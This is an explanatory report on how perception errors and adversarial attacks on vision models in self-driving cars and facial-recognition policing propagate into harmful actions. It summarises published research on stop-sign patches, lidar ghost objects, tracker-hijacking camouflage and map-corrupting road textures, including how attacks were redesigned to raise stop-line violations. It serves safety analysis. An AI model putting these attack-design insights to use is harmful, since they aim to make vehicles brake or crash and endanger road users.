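# Vision models in self-driving cars and surveillance: how perception failures and attacks lead to harmful actions

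## What do vision models do in cars and in surveillance, and why are their errors dangerous?

A vision model is a program that takes in camera images and outputs statements about them, a job engineers call perception. Nearly all vision models today are neural networks trained on large numbers of labelled images. The output might be "pedestrian, 20 m ahead" in a car or "this face resembles someone on the list" in a surveillance system. It leads to a physical act, such as a car braking or a police officer walking up to a stranger.

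Vision models are now in routine use in both cars and surveillance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driverless cars carrying passengers in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). London's Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in a year and credits the scans with more than 1,100 arrests, or roughly one for every 3,800 faces (Biometric Update, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

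### The driving chain

Take a car doing 50 km/h in a town street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 m ahead.

The car's sensors pick her up first. Cameras supply detailed pictures but measure distance poorly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, capturing less detail but measuring speed well even in fog. Companies disagree about how much of this equipment a car needs. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system, compared with 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla.

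Next, a detection model marks a region of the camera image and labels it "pedestrian". Sensor fusion then combines this with data from the other sensors, so that the camera's label and the lidar's distance are attached to the same object. Designers can merge the raw data or intermediate features early, or process each sensor's data separately and compare the results late. Gupta and Passerone note that early merging lets a disturbance in one sensor spread into the shared picture of the scene, while late merging makes cross-checks easier but may lose some of the benefit of joint reasoning.

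Each detection covers a single frame, so tracking links detections across successive frames into one object with a position and a speed, such as a pedestrian walking left to right at a normal pace. Prediction extends the pedestrian's path a few seconds into the future, where it crosses the car's lane. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car that avoid her, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, treat this modular sequence as the canonical design for self-driving cars. Some newer systems combine several of the stages in one large network.

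The sequence is a closed loop in which each action changes the next input. Once the car slows, the pedestrian appears in a slightly different place in the next frame, and the software computes everything again. A detector that missed her in one frame may find her in the next, correcting the error. But a small steering error can give the camera a worse view, which can lead to a larger error.

### The surveillance chain

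British police use of live facial recognition is a good example because the procedure is public. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the professional guidance for forces in England and Wales, divides the technical operation into six stages. Well before anyone walks past a camera, police compile a watch list of faces to compare with each passer-by's, and software converts every face on the list into a string of numbers.

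A camera films a commuter crossing a station concourse as she enters what the guidance calls the zone of recognition. The software finds her face, converts it into numbers in the same way, and scores their similarity to each entry on the list. If no score passes a set threshold, the force must delete her biometric data immediately. If one does, an alert with two pictures appears on an officer's screen. According to a paper published by the UK Parliament, the officer first judges whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to approach the person, and then what action to take, if any.

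Other surveillance systems also start with a camera and end with a guard or officer, but they process the image differently. A number-plate reader compares characters instead of faces. A weapon detector has no watch list and classifies what it sees as a gun or not a gun.

A false alert flags the wrong person, vehicle or object, and the rate of false alerts depends heavily on whether it is calculated per scan or per alert. In a six-month trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to figures obtained by Liberty Investigates and reported by Biometric Update. The error rate was under 0.0002% per scan and 100% per alert. One alert is far too few to estimate a rate from, but the example shows why an accuracy figure means little without its denominator.

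### What makes perception safety-critical

Many vision model errors are harmless. If a phone files a photo of a dog under "cats", its owner can fix it next week. A car has far less time to correct an error. At 50 km/h, it covers about 14 m every second. If it can brake at 7 m/s², a hard stop on dry road, it needs roughly 14 m to stop. When a pedestrian is 20 m ahead, that leaves about 6 m, or a little under half a second, for all the stages before braking. If the detector overlooks her for that long, the car can't stop before reaching her, even if it detects her perfectly afterwards.

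Police responding to a surveillance alert have more time than that, though not always much. If the person flagged is walking through a crowd to catch a train, an officer has only until she reaches it to decide whether to stop her.

Most of the people at risk have not agreed to it. A robotaxi passenger has at least ordered the ride, but pedestrians have made no such choice, and neither have drivers behind the car, who may hit it if it brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. Surveillance comes closer to offering a choice, because College of Policing's *Where* calls for forces to put up signs early enough for people to exercise their right to stay out of the zone. It is debatable how real that choice is for someone who has to catch a train. Anyone harmed by a false alert is, by definition, someone the police were not looking for at that moment.

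### Who can still stop the error

How much a perception error matters depends on who or what can intervene before the system acts on it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, defines the six levels usually used to describe automation in cars. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains the levels by who drives and who watches the road.

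| Level | SAE name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives | Takes over on request |
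| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives within limited service areas | Rides |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere | Rides |

The important division is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the system assists a human driver, who must notice when it misses something. Level 3 is awkward because the person may look away but must be ready to take over again. From level 4 upwards, nobody in the car has to watch for mistakes. Designers instead restrict a level 4 car to the roads, speeds and weather it can manage, which are called its operational design domain. A level 5 car would have to cope with all roads and conditions.

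When reading a crash report, it matters that SAE assigns a level to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in a car park. It also matters that the level describes the role the design assigns to the person, even if the person doesn't perform it, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The safety of a level 2 system can therefore depend on supervision that nobody is providing. NHTSA says that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention. The public uses driverless cars through taxi services.

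Surveillance similarly divides into live alerts and searches of recorded footage. A search starts after a crime. According to the British government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, investigators send an image from CCTV, a doorbell or a phone to a trained operator. Software compares the image with custody photographs in the Police National Database and lists the most similar faces. The operator then decides whether any of them matches, and an investigating officer makes further checks.

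A live system raises no alert for almost everyone it scans, but a search for the most similar faces always returns one, even if the culprit has never been arrested, unless the software also applies a cut-off. Police have more time to check the result of such a search because no suspect is walking away, but this makes it safer only if they use the time well. In January 2026 police arrested a software engineer, Alvi Choudhury, after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary, and held him for nearly ten hours. The force responsible for the investigation said its officers had made their own visual assessment, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

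The main contrast between the two sectors is that the vision model's output goes mostly to more software in a car and mostly to a person in surveillance. This leads to most of the other differences in how errors spread and which safeguards make sense. A car that has detected a phantom obstacle will brake unless a driver overrides it, and a robotaxi has no driver to do so. A false facial recognition alert has no effect unless an officer acts on it. Some face recognition systems do act without a person, such as a door lock that opens or stays shut depending on a face match. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this lock as an example of the simplest kind of system exposed to attacks on perception.

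### Faults, gaps and attacks

A wrong output can have quite different causes, and the remedies differ accordingly.

A random fault is a physical failure, such as a loose cable, a mud-covered lens or a failed radar unit. Such faults occur at some average rate, regardless of what is in front of the car. Engineers have dealt with them for decades by adding backup parts. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million.

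In a capability gap, everything works as built, but the model is not good enough for the scene. Gupta and Passerone point to results on KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes, where detectors struggle with bad weather, partly hidden objects and variation in size. Surveillance models can similarly struggle to distinguish people who look alike. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live system matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother, according to Biometric Update. Adding a second copy of the same model does not help, because it has the same gap, as does every other car in the fleet. The remedies are better training data, a different kind of sensor, or keeping the system out of conditions it cannot handle.

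The arithmetic above doesn't hold for attacks, because attackers cause errors deliberately. Safety engineers normally ask how often a dangerous input will occur, and a misreading that happens once in a million scenes may be tolerable if those scenes come up at random. An attacker searches for such a scene and builds it, for example at a junction, where every passing car with the same software will encounter it. If the attack fails, he can try a variation the next day. High average accuracy on ordinary roads therefore doesn't limit how often cars misread the scene at that junction.

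Attacks also undermine the assumption that sensors fail independently. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that adding more sensors helps against random disturbances but not against an attacker who knows and targets a particular sensor. Mixing sensor types is a better defense, but an incomplete one. Gupta and Passerone cite work with 3D-printed objects designed to defeat camera and lidar together, and the one-in-100-million figure no longer applies to such an attack.

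### Adversarial examples

The best-known tool for such attacks is the adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. Researchers first described the effect in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) recounts a well-known demonstration in which a change too faint for people to notice made a model label a photo of a dog as an ostrich.

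To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and a model is a function M that turns the list I into a label ℓ. Akhtar and colleagues write the attacker's problem as finding a small change ρ such that

M(I + ρ) → ℓ̃, with ℓ̃ ≠ ℓ and ‖ρ‖ < η.

The attacker has to change the model's label for an image while keeping the size of the alteration under a limit η, chosen so that a human sees nothing odd. Random noise this small rarely changes the label, so the attacker calculates thousands of tiny adjustments that all push the model's output in the same direction.

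Adversarial examples are a practical concern partly because models often misclassify them with high confidence, so a later stage cannot rely on discarding low-confidence answers to remove the errors. Some adversarial changes also fool a model when applied to almost any image. An example computed for one model frequently fools another, so an attacker without access to a company's software can develop an attack on a substitute model.

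The dog and ostrich case was a digital attack, in which the attacker edits the image file itself. Someone standing beside a road can't do that. A physical attack instead alters the real object in front of the camera, and the change can be visible as long as passers-by don't find it suspicious. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model classified it as an 80 km/h sign.

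A hiding attack makes a system miss a real object. For example, a printed pattern on a car's bonnet kept a widely used detector from finding the car. An appearing attack makes a system report something that is not there, as when posters on the road surface led detectors to report non-existent objects. Both examples are component-level results, which describe one model in isolation. The system-level effect is what the whole car or police operation then does, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a successful attack on a component does not guarantee harm from the system. Much of the alarm about altered road signs is based on component-level results alone.

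### Where an attacker can act

The scene is the easiest place for an attacker to interfere. Anyone who can stand near signs, clothing, road surfaces or lighting can alter them, and Gupta and Passerone rate the skill needed for a printed patch as low. But the attacker controls little else, and the distance, angle and weather keep changing as the car approaches.

An attacker can also target the sensor, for instance by firing a laser into a lidar so that it registers points where there is nothing, or by using flickering lights to add stripes, invisible to people on the street, to a camera's image. These attacks require equipment and calibration. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed as medium for lidar and medium to high for radar.

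Attackers can tamper with the model and its training data long before the car is on the road. Someone who can slip manipulated images into the training set may plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. Facial recognition systems also rely on a watch list, and anyone who can alter it can change who gets stopped.

Finally, attackers can target the network and the device, including the links between camera and computer, the messages that cars exchange with each other and with roadside equipment, and the computers themselves. Li and colleagues describe an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system has processed it. Tsai and colleagues also list false commands sent straight to the steering or brakes, which bypass perception. Similarly, an intruder who controls a networked surveillance camera can choose what picture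 the operator gets.

Attacks that affect more vehicles tend to require more access. A patch on a sign costs little but affects only the vehicles that pass it. Altering a company's model requires privileged access that few outsiders have, but the altered model then reaches every car that installs the update.

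## How does a perception error reach the brakes and the steering?

In a car with a modular driving system, the vision model's output passes through fusion, tracking, prediction, planning and control before it affects the brakes or the steering. An error that any of these stages corrects doesn't affect how the car moves. But the mechanisms that correct small errors can also enlarge others. For example, a tracker that keeps following a pedestrian through one bad frame will also keep following an object that isn't really there.

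In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) study what they call failure chains, which run from the thing an attacker alters, through the model's input and its wrong output, to something the car visibly does. They count a failure as system-level only when the car's behavior departs from its functional or safety requirements. Research that follows an attack this far is rare, and their review started with 9,748 papers and ended with 21.

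### The System Error Propagation Graph

In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues drew each attack as a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are attacks, such as a laser aimed at a lidar; errors inside the system, such as a false obstacle; and physical impacts, such as hard braking or a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that an error must meet to reach the next node.

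The conditions refer to the error's continuity, distance, precision and intensity. Continuity is low if the error appears in a single frame, medium if it comes and goes over several frames, and high if it appears in every frame. Distance is how far the error is from the car, precision is how exactly the attacker controls it, and intensity is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. The graph also records whether the car is moving and whether the error changes over time.

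An error keeps its properties from one stage to the next unless a rule changes them. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames, for example, gets medium continuity at most. The main rules for the later stages are these:

| Step | What the error needs in order to pass | How the step can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | It must dominate the combined estimate | Weakens or removes it |
| Tracking | Medium continuity, and change over time | Turns an intermittent error into a continuous one |
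| Prediction | High continuity, and change over time | Turns a medium-distance error into a close one |
| Planning | Often, a particular traffic situation | Turns it into a wrong path or speed |
| Collision or hard braking | It must be close to a moving car | Ends the chain |

Combining tracking with prediction creates a safety problem. An intermittent perception error could not pass directly into prediction, but the tracker turns it into output continuous enough to do so.

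The ratings are expert judgments. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen researchers in vehicle security also checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every point. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. A graph can therefore show that an error could plausibly follow a path, but not how likely that is. The graphs also cover only modular systems, because a car driven by one large network has no separate stages to connect.

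### What each stage absorbs and enlarges

Attackers struggle to make the detector produce exactly the error they want. Rain, glare and sensor noise change how a camera records a pattern, and an outsider rarely knows which hardware and software the car uses. Zhang and colleagues find that these uncertainties often make attacks less precise, and they doubt some published attacks for the same reason. One such attack sends a car false satellite positions to distort its lidar data, but calculating those positions requires the car's own lidar scan, which an attacker is unlikely to have.

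Nearby objects are also harder to fake or hide because they fill more pixels and return more laser points, so the attacker needs a more exact signal. But nearby errors are the ones that force the car to react immediately. According to the review, many studies demonstrate an error without checking whether it was close enough to cause such a reaction.

Fusion stops many errors that affect a single sensor. If an attacker removes a car from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. The error remains if the system gives lidar more weight than the camera in that situation, or if the attack affects both sensors. Nobody knows how often this happens, because researchers had tested only 4 of the review's 59 detection and localization attacks on a system with fusion.

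Tracking comes next, and many trackers use a Kalman filter. The filter predicts an object's position in the next frame, then takes a weighted average of the predicted and detected positions, giving more weight to whichever is usually more reliable. A single odd detection therefore moves the estimate only a little, and a single missed detection doesn't end the track. An attacker has to sustain the error over successive frames to overcome this, so the outcome of many attacks depends on continuity, according to the review.

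In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit the first attack on multi-object tracking to *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, by Yunhan Jia and colleagues (2020). Jia's team shifted an object's detection box in a consistent direction over a few frames. The tracker treated the shift as real movement and assigned the object a false path, an effect known as tracker hijacking. An attacker therefore no longer had to make an object vanish from frame after frame to cause a dangerous error. But the work dealt with boxes in the two-dimensional camera image, and Ju and colleagues list it among the studies that did not show an effect on the whole system.

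A wrong label can also interrupt the tracking of an object. Using recorded drives from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object, and after half a second it discarded the car's track and history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car had no predicted path. The result depends on how the tracker and predictor work, but two widely used open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, use an object's type when tracking it.

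Prediction enlarges errors by multiplying them by time. If a tracker wrongly gives a car a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s and a predictor extends that motion for four seconds, the car's predicted position will be off by 2 m, enough to put it in the next lane. The review concludes that tracking and prediction together can make up for an attacker's inability to fake objects at close range, but only if the original error is precise and sustained. But in an earlier experiment by the same lead author, keeping a prediction wrong over six frames was much harder than making it wrong in one.

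Production-style software can also be less fragile than research versions. Apollo smooths an object's past positions before predicting its path. Researchers have attacked its neural predictor, but Apollo uses that predictor only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for objects that barely move. One published attack creates a false path from small errors in a parked car's position, but Apollo would not predict a path for a parked car. Zhang and colleagues conclude that connecting a detector, a tracker and a predictor in a laboratory doesn't reproduce how a real system responds.

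Localization, the car's estimate of its own position, affects several stages. The car measures other road users relative to itself and then places them on a map, so an error in its own position shifts all of theirs. In a test on the nuScenes dataset, a localization error of less than 1 m made the predictor forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, even though the detector and tracker were working correctly. The review reports this spread beyond localization as a separate finding.

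Whether the planner then does anything dangerous depends on the traffic. A false obstacle directly ahead calls for braking in almost any situation. Missing a stop sign is dangerous if another car is crossing, and wrongly perceiving that another vehicle is changing lanes is dangerous if that vehicle is alongside or just ahead. The review finds that attacks causing indirect errors like these last two do harm only in carefully arranged scenes. But planners also have weaknesses of their own, and researchers have made them brake or detour by placing objects at selected spots.

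Control is the last stage, where a car's weight and its limits on braking and steering smooth out very brief commands. An earlier study cited by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that many successful attacks on models had no effect on the vehicle, largely because the attacks' designers had ignored physical properties such as acceleration limits, steering rates and sensor positions. Some newer designs let neural networks steer and brake using features from the vision models. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that a disturbance in perception can directly alter low-level control in these designs.

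### A missed object

*The detector misses a car → no other sensor restores it → the tracker drops it → the planner treats the space as free → collision.*

The tracker is the main protection here, but only for objects it is already tracking. If the car ahead disappears from the detections for a tenth of a second, the tracker can estimate its position from its last known motion. If the gap lasts long enough, the tracker deletes the car, as it did with the mislabelled car after half a second. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has no earlier track, so a miss in the first frames immediately leaves less time to brake.

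Hiding attacks therefore need high continuity at close range, where hiding is hardest. In one lidar experiment in Zhang and colleagues' review, researchers used certain equipment to hide an object as close as 5 m away, but the attack weakened as the object came nearer. A car driving towards a hidden obstacle may therefore eventually detect it, but late, and whether the car can still avoid a crash depends on its speed.

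### A false object

*A laser adds a false vehicle → lidar outweighs the camera → the tracker gives it a path → the predictor extends the path into the car's lane → hard braking.*

Zhang and colleagues use this example to explain their graph, and in it the attack can reach the brakes by two routes. On the direct route, the attacker places a ghost vehicle immediately in front of the car. The planner would have to brake, but faking an object within 5 m is still difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. A ghost at medium range is easier to create but has no direct effect, because the car has no reason to brake for a vehicle some distance away in another lane.

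The indirect route places the ghost at medium range and relies on the car's own software to turn it into a close-range threat. Suppose the ghost appears 25 m ahead in the next lane, shows up in seven frames out of ten, and is slightly nearer to the car's lane each time. This medium continuity is enough for the tracker, which fills in the three missing frames and gives the ghost a steady sideways speed. The predictor extends this movement by a few seconds and predicts that the ghost will cut in front of the car. The planner then brakes hard to avoid a collision at close range, although the attacker never placed anything close to the car.

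Zhang and colleagues consider this route more feasible than the direct one because current equipment can produce a moving ghost over several frames. However, they deduced it from their rules, and their experiments tested other attacks. The ghost would also have to remain after fusion with camera images that show an empty lane.

### A displaced object

*A pattern shifts a real vehicle's box a little further in each frame → the tracker reports sideways movement → the predictor forecasts a cut-in → braking.*

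Ju and colleagues tested a complete chain of this type, using a camera attack. They designed a fixed camouflage pattern for the body of a parked or moving vehicle. A passing car's camera captures the pattern from a different angle in each frame, and they designed it so that its effect grows as the angle changes. As a result, the detector still finds the vehicle but places it further and further to one side. Designers of earlier camouflage had tried to make their patterns work equally well from every angle.

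They added the camouflage digitally to nuScenes images and fed these to three camera-based detectors. Two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software processed the detections. For the main tests, they designed the pattern using four fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest. Over three frames, the vehicle's reported position moved by 0.12 m, 0.29 m and 0.52 m on average.

Even a shift of half a metre can matter, because its steady increase looks like motion. If the frames are half a second apart, the box has moved 0.40 m in one second, and a predictor that extended this speed for five more seconds would place the vehicle about 2.5 m from its true position. The actual average errors in the predicted paths were 2.84 m and 3.02 m for the two sets of software. In one case, the predicted path came within 0.18 m of the car's planned route.

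The attack's stated goal was to make the car brake hard within the three frames, and its success rate averaged 55.3% with one set of software and 62.2% with the other. Ju and colleagues count any braking of 3 m/s² or more as hard, which is less than half the 7 m/s² of an emergency stop on dry road. The paper's headline figure of 87.5% means seven scenes out of eight, and it comes from testing the pattern on the same scenes the researchers used to design it.

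One comparison suggests that the pattern of movement matters as well as its size. When Ju and colleagues dropped the requirement that the shift grow steadily, the final displacement fell by a quarter, from 0.68 m to 0.51 m. The success rate fell by more, from 57.5% to 26.7% with the first set of software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the second.

The attack needs detailed knowledge of the victim's detector, and a pattern made for one detector moved the box by at most 0.13 m on another. The tested systems had only cameras, whereas a lidar would normally measure the vehicle's actual position. The tests did not include a car driving past a real camouflaged vehicle, and three frames are too few to show whether the car would have released the brakes a moment later.

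### A wrong map or lane

*The model misses a road edge → the planner treats the ground beyond it as road → the path leaves the lane or the road.* Or: *the model reports an edge across the lane → the planner stops or swerves.*

Some cars use their cameras to map lane dividers, road edges and crossings as they drive, which is called online map construction. The planner uses this map directly, so a map error can reach it without passing through tracking and prediction. The error can also distort the predicted paths of other vehicles, because those predictions rely on the assumption that drivers mostly follow lanes.

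In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for plausible changes to a road's appearance that would corrupt the map. They used an image generator trained on real driving scenes to alter shadows and surface textures without changing the road's layout. A standard path-search program then planned a route on the resulting map. They tried to remove edges in 100 scenes and add them in another 100.

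Removing road edges reduced the number the model detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. The planned path crossed a road edge in 52% of scenes. In 33%, it made a false stop (more than 5 m short of its goal) or a large detour (more than 3.5 m sideways). Adding edges raised the count from 9.01 to 10.89. This also caused false stops or large detours in 33% of scenes, and 15% of paths crossed a real edge.

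The paper also reports that the removal attack corrupted 96% of planned paths, but this figure counts any increase in the planner's cost score, however small. By the same measure, a printed patch in the other experiment that removed only 0.06 edges per scene corrupted 87% of paths, yet it caused false stops in only 5%. The off-road and false-stop rates indicate danger much better.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much map error a planner can tolerate without an attack. On 6,008 unaltered samples, the model missed at least one road edge or divider in 97.5% of them, and 2.6 on average. Most of these were lines that came out slightly too short, which the planner could handle. The researchers then selected 150 of the worst samples, in three groups of 50. In two of the groups, 24% and 28% of paths crossed a road edge. The number of missed lines is therefore a poor measure of safety unless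 their location is also considered.

Each of these plans was calculated from a single moment, but a moving car would get a new view, and possibly a better map, a fraction of a second later. There is less evidence that such changes work outside a computer. The team drew the main outlines of its patterns in chalk on a closed road, and the model's detections changed in the intended direction. This is a component-level result because no car steered by that map.

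### A late detection

*The detector takes too long → its output describes an earlier scene → fusion combines old and new positions → the system misplaces or misses an object → braking starts too late.*

A detection can be correct in every respect except timing. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 20 m ahead, the car hits her at about 11 km/h if it starts braking after half a second, and at about 37 km/h if it starts after a full second.

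Delay causes another problem when it affects only one sensor. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a system that combines lidar with cameras. The fused output misplaced some vehicles and left out one just 10 m ahead. Tests of badly synchronized sensors usually assume delays under half a second, but the review cites attacks that delayed detection by more than 8 seconds in some cases. Delay attacks need little precision because they don't have to alter any particular detection. Their effect depends heavily on relative speed. In one second, the distance to a vehicle travelling at the same speed as the car barely changes, but a crossing pedestrian moves to a different position.

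### What control theory can prove

The graph shows which routes an error can take. To find out how many errors a car can tolerate, engineers need numbers, and one approach is to stop modelling the vision system in detail and model only its mistakes. Engineers call this a perception error model, and Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write it as

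perceived world = W + ε,

where W is the actual world and ε is the error. Simulators can add such errors to a simple virtual world without rendering realistic camera images. Yan and colleagues use the model for something simulation can't provide, a proof that covers every possible run of a system.

The error term combines random noise, which makes each measurement slightly wrong, with missed detections, which occur as the detector switches between "detected" and "missed" states at fixed average rates. The example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Let x stand for the errors in distance and relative speed. In the detected state, the controller receives noisy values for both. In the missed state, it receives only a rough relative speed and no distance, so it temporarily cannot correct the gap.

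The question is whether the gap stays under control in the long run. Yan and colleagues prove that it does if they can find a positive definite matrix Pᵢ for each detector state i such that

AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼPⱼ < 0.

Here Aᵢ describes how the car and its controller change the error in state i, and qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from state i to state j. The quantity xᵀPᵢx measures the total error. The first two terms give the controller's effect on this quantity, and the sum gives the effect of switching between states. If the expression is negative in every state, the expected error shrinks until noise stops it from shrinking further. The condition can hold even if the controller fails to reduce the error during a miss, provided the detector recovers quickly enough.

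The proof also limits how large the remaining error can be. In the long run,

E[xᵀx] ≤ γ₃c₁ / (γ₁γ₂).

The left side is the average squared error. On the right, c₁ is the noise that enters through the controller, γ₁ measures how fast the error shrinks, and γ₂ and γ₃ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrices Pᵢ. A controller that reacts strongly to a change in distance also reacts strongly to noise in the measured distance, so a faster response can make the gap less accurate and the ride rougher.

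Yan and colleagues compared a controller designed by this method with three common alternatives in simulation. In the easier tests, the detector missed the car ahead about every two seconds, for a quarter of a second on average, or 11% of the time. All four controllers kept the gap stable when the car ahead drove steadily, but two of the alternatives became noticeably less accurate when it kept changing speed. The researchers then made the misses more frequent, without changing their average length, so that the detector missed the car about 43% of the time. Only the new controller kept the gap under control, and simulations of the others included collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds.

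The guarantee limits an average, so the car can still crash on an individual run. It also assumes that the designers know the miss rate and the noise level in advance, though both change with weather, traffic and light. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also leave out bias, meaning errors that are consistently in the same direction. The camouflage attack produces such an error, and an attacker who hides an object at one junction doesn't cause misses at a steady random rate.

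The controller also needs the detector's current state as an input, because it uses different settings after a miss. That information is realistically available when the system loses a car it was already tracking. If no sensor ever reported the car, nothing triggers the change in settings.

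## How often does fooling the vision model fool the whole car?

Most published attacks on car vision were tested only on the model, so nobody knows how often they would fool the whole car. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 and found that only 25.4% of the work included a test of the whole driving system. For camera object detection, the most heavily studied target, the share was 7.4%. In similar reviews, the share was 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech recognition. Whole-system tests are probably rarer for cars partly because a self-driving research car costs about $250,000.

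To do harm, an attack has to work through physical changes to the scene, because someone at the roadside can't edit the model's input pixels directly. The model's error then has to cause a driving error, but later stages may correct or ignore it. For example, Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from the tracker-hijacking paper that fooling a detector in as many as 98% of frames may not be enough to affect the tracker.

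Researchers made progress on the first gap quite early. In 2017 one group wrote that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in self-driving cars, and in 2018 two others demonstrated attacks on object detectors with printed signs. The second gap got much less attention. Shen and colleagues ran three published stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator, at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph and in varied light and weather. Two of the attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m, yet it succeeded only at 10 mph, where the car moved slowly enough for the tracker to drop the sign.

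Shen and colleagues compared simulated detections with those from 20 real drives past one of the printed signs and found an average correlation of 0.75, so the simulator is a reasonable guide to which attacks work, but not to the exact rates.

### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs carrying three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They ran the video through four detectors and recorded how often each one found the sign at each distance. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign while the software discarded detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the car's software was realistic, including a planner from Baidu's Apollo.

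The detectors missed the altered sign in up to 71.2% of cases, and in about 45% on average across the five pairings of attack and detector. None of the attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, as long as the car handled an unaltered sign correctly.

The 71.2% figure makes the attack look more effective than it was. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, an old one called YOLOv2, could not find even a clean sign beyond 20 m. Averaging the published figures for the clean sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

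Timing is the stronger explanation for the zero. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 m to stop. SIB hid the sign from one detector well at long range, but between 15 and 20 m the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. So the tracker was already following the sign when the car had to start braking. Misses closer than that came too late to help the attacker, and misses much further away didn't matter if the detector then found the sign in time.

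### Attacks designed around the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then asked whether an attacker who understood this could do better. They made two changes to the existing attacks and called the result SysAdv.

The first change was to account for how often the sign appears at each size, since earlier attacks had treated every size as equally common. In a simple camera model, a sign of width L at distance D has an image of size s = Lf/D, where f is the focal length. A car at constant speed spends the same time on every metre of road, so the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². The sign stays small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. The second change was to concentrate on the stretch of road from where the detector can first find a clean sign to where the car must start braking.

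| Attack and detector | Miss rate, all distances | Miss rate, critical stretch | Stop-line violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

Violations rose from zero to an average of about 70%. The first change alone raised them by about 20 percentage points, and the second alone by about 28. The 10% figure required an extra adjustment, because the redesigned pattern initially failed between 10 and 15 m and the car kept track of the sign. The overall miss rate was consistently a poor guide to violations. For RP2, it rose by only 17 points, while violations went from none of the ten runs to all of them.

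So the original attacks failed partly because they were designed for the wrong goal, and their failure is weak evidence of what a better-informed attacker could do. The zero violation rate also depended on how hard the car braked. In further tests with FTE at 35 mph, the original attack caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs when the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². Stopping from that speed takes about 36 m at the gentler rate and 20 m at the harder one, so a car that brakes gently has to recognize the sign from further away, where the attack works best.

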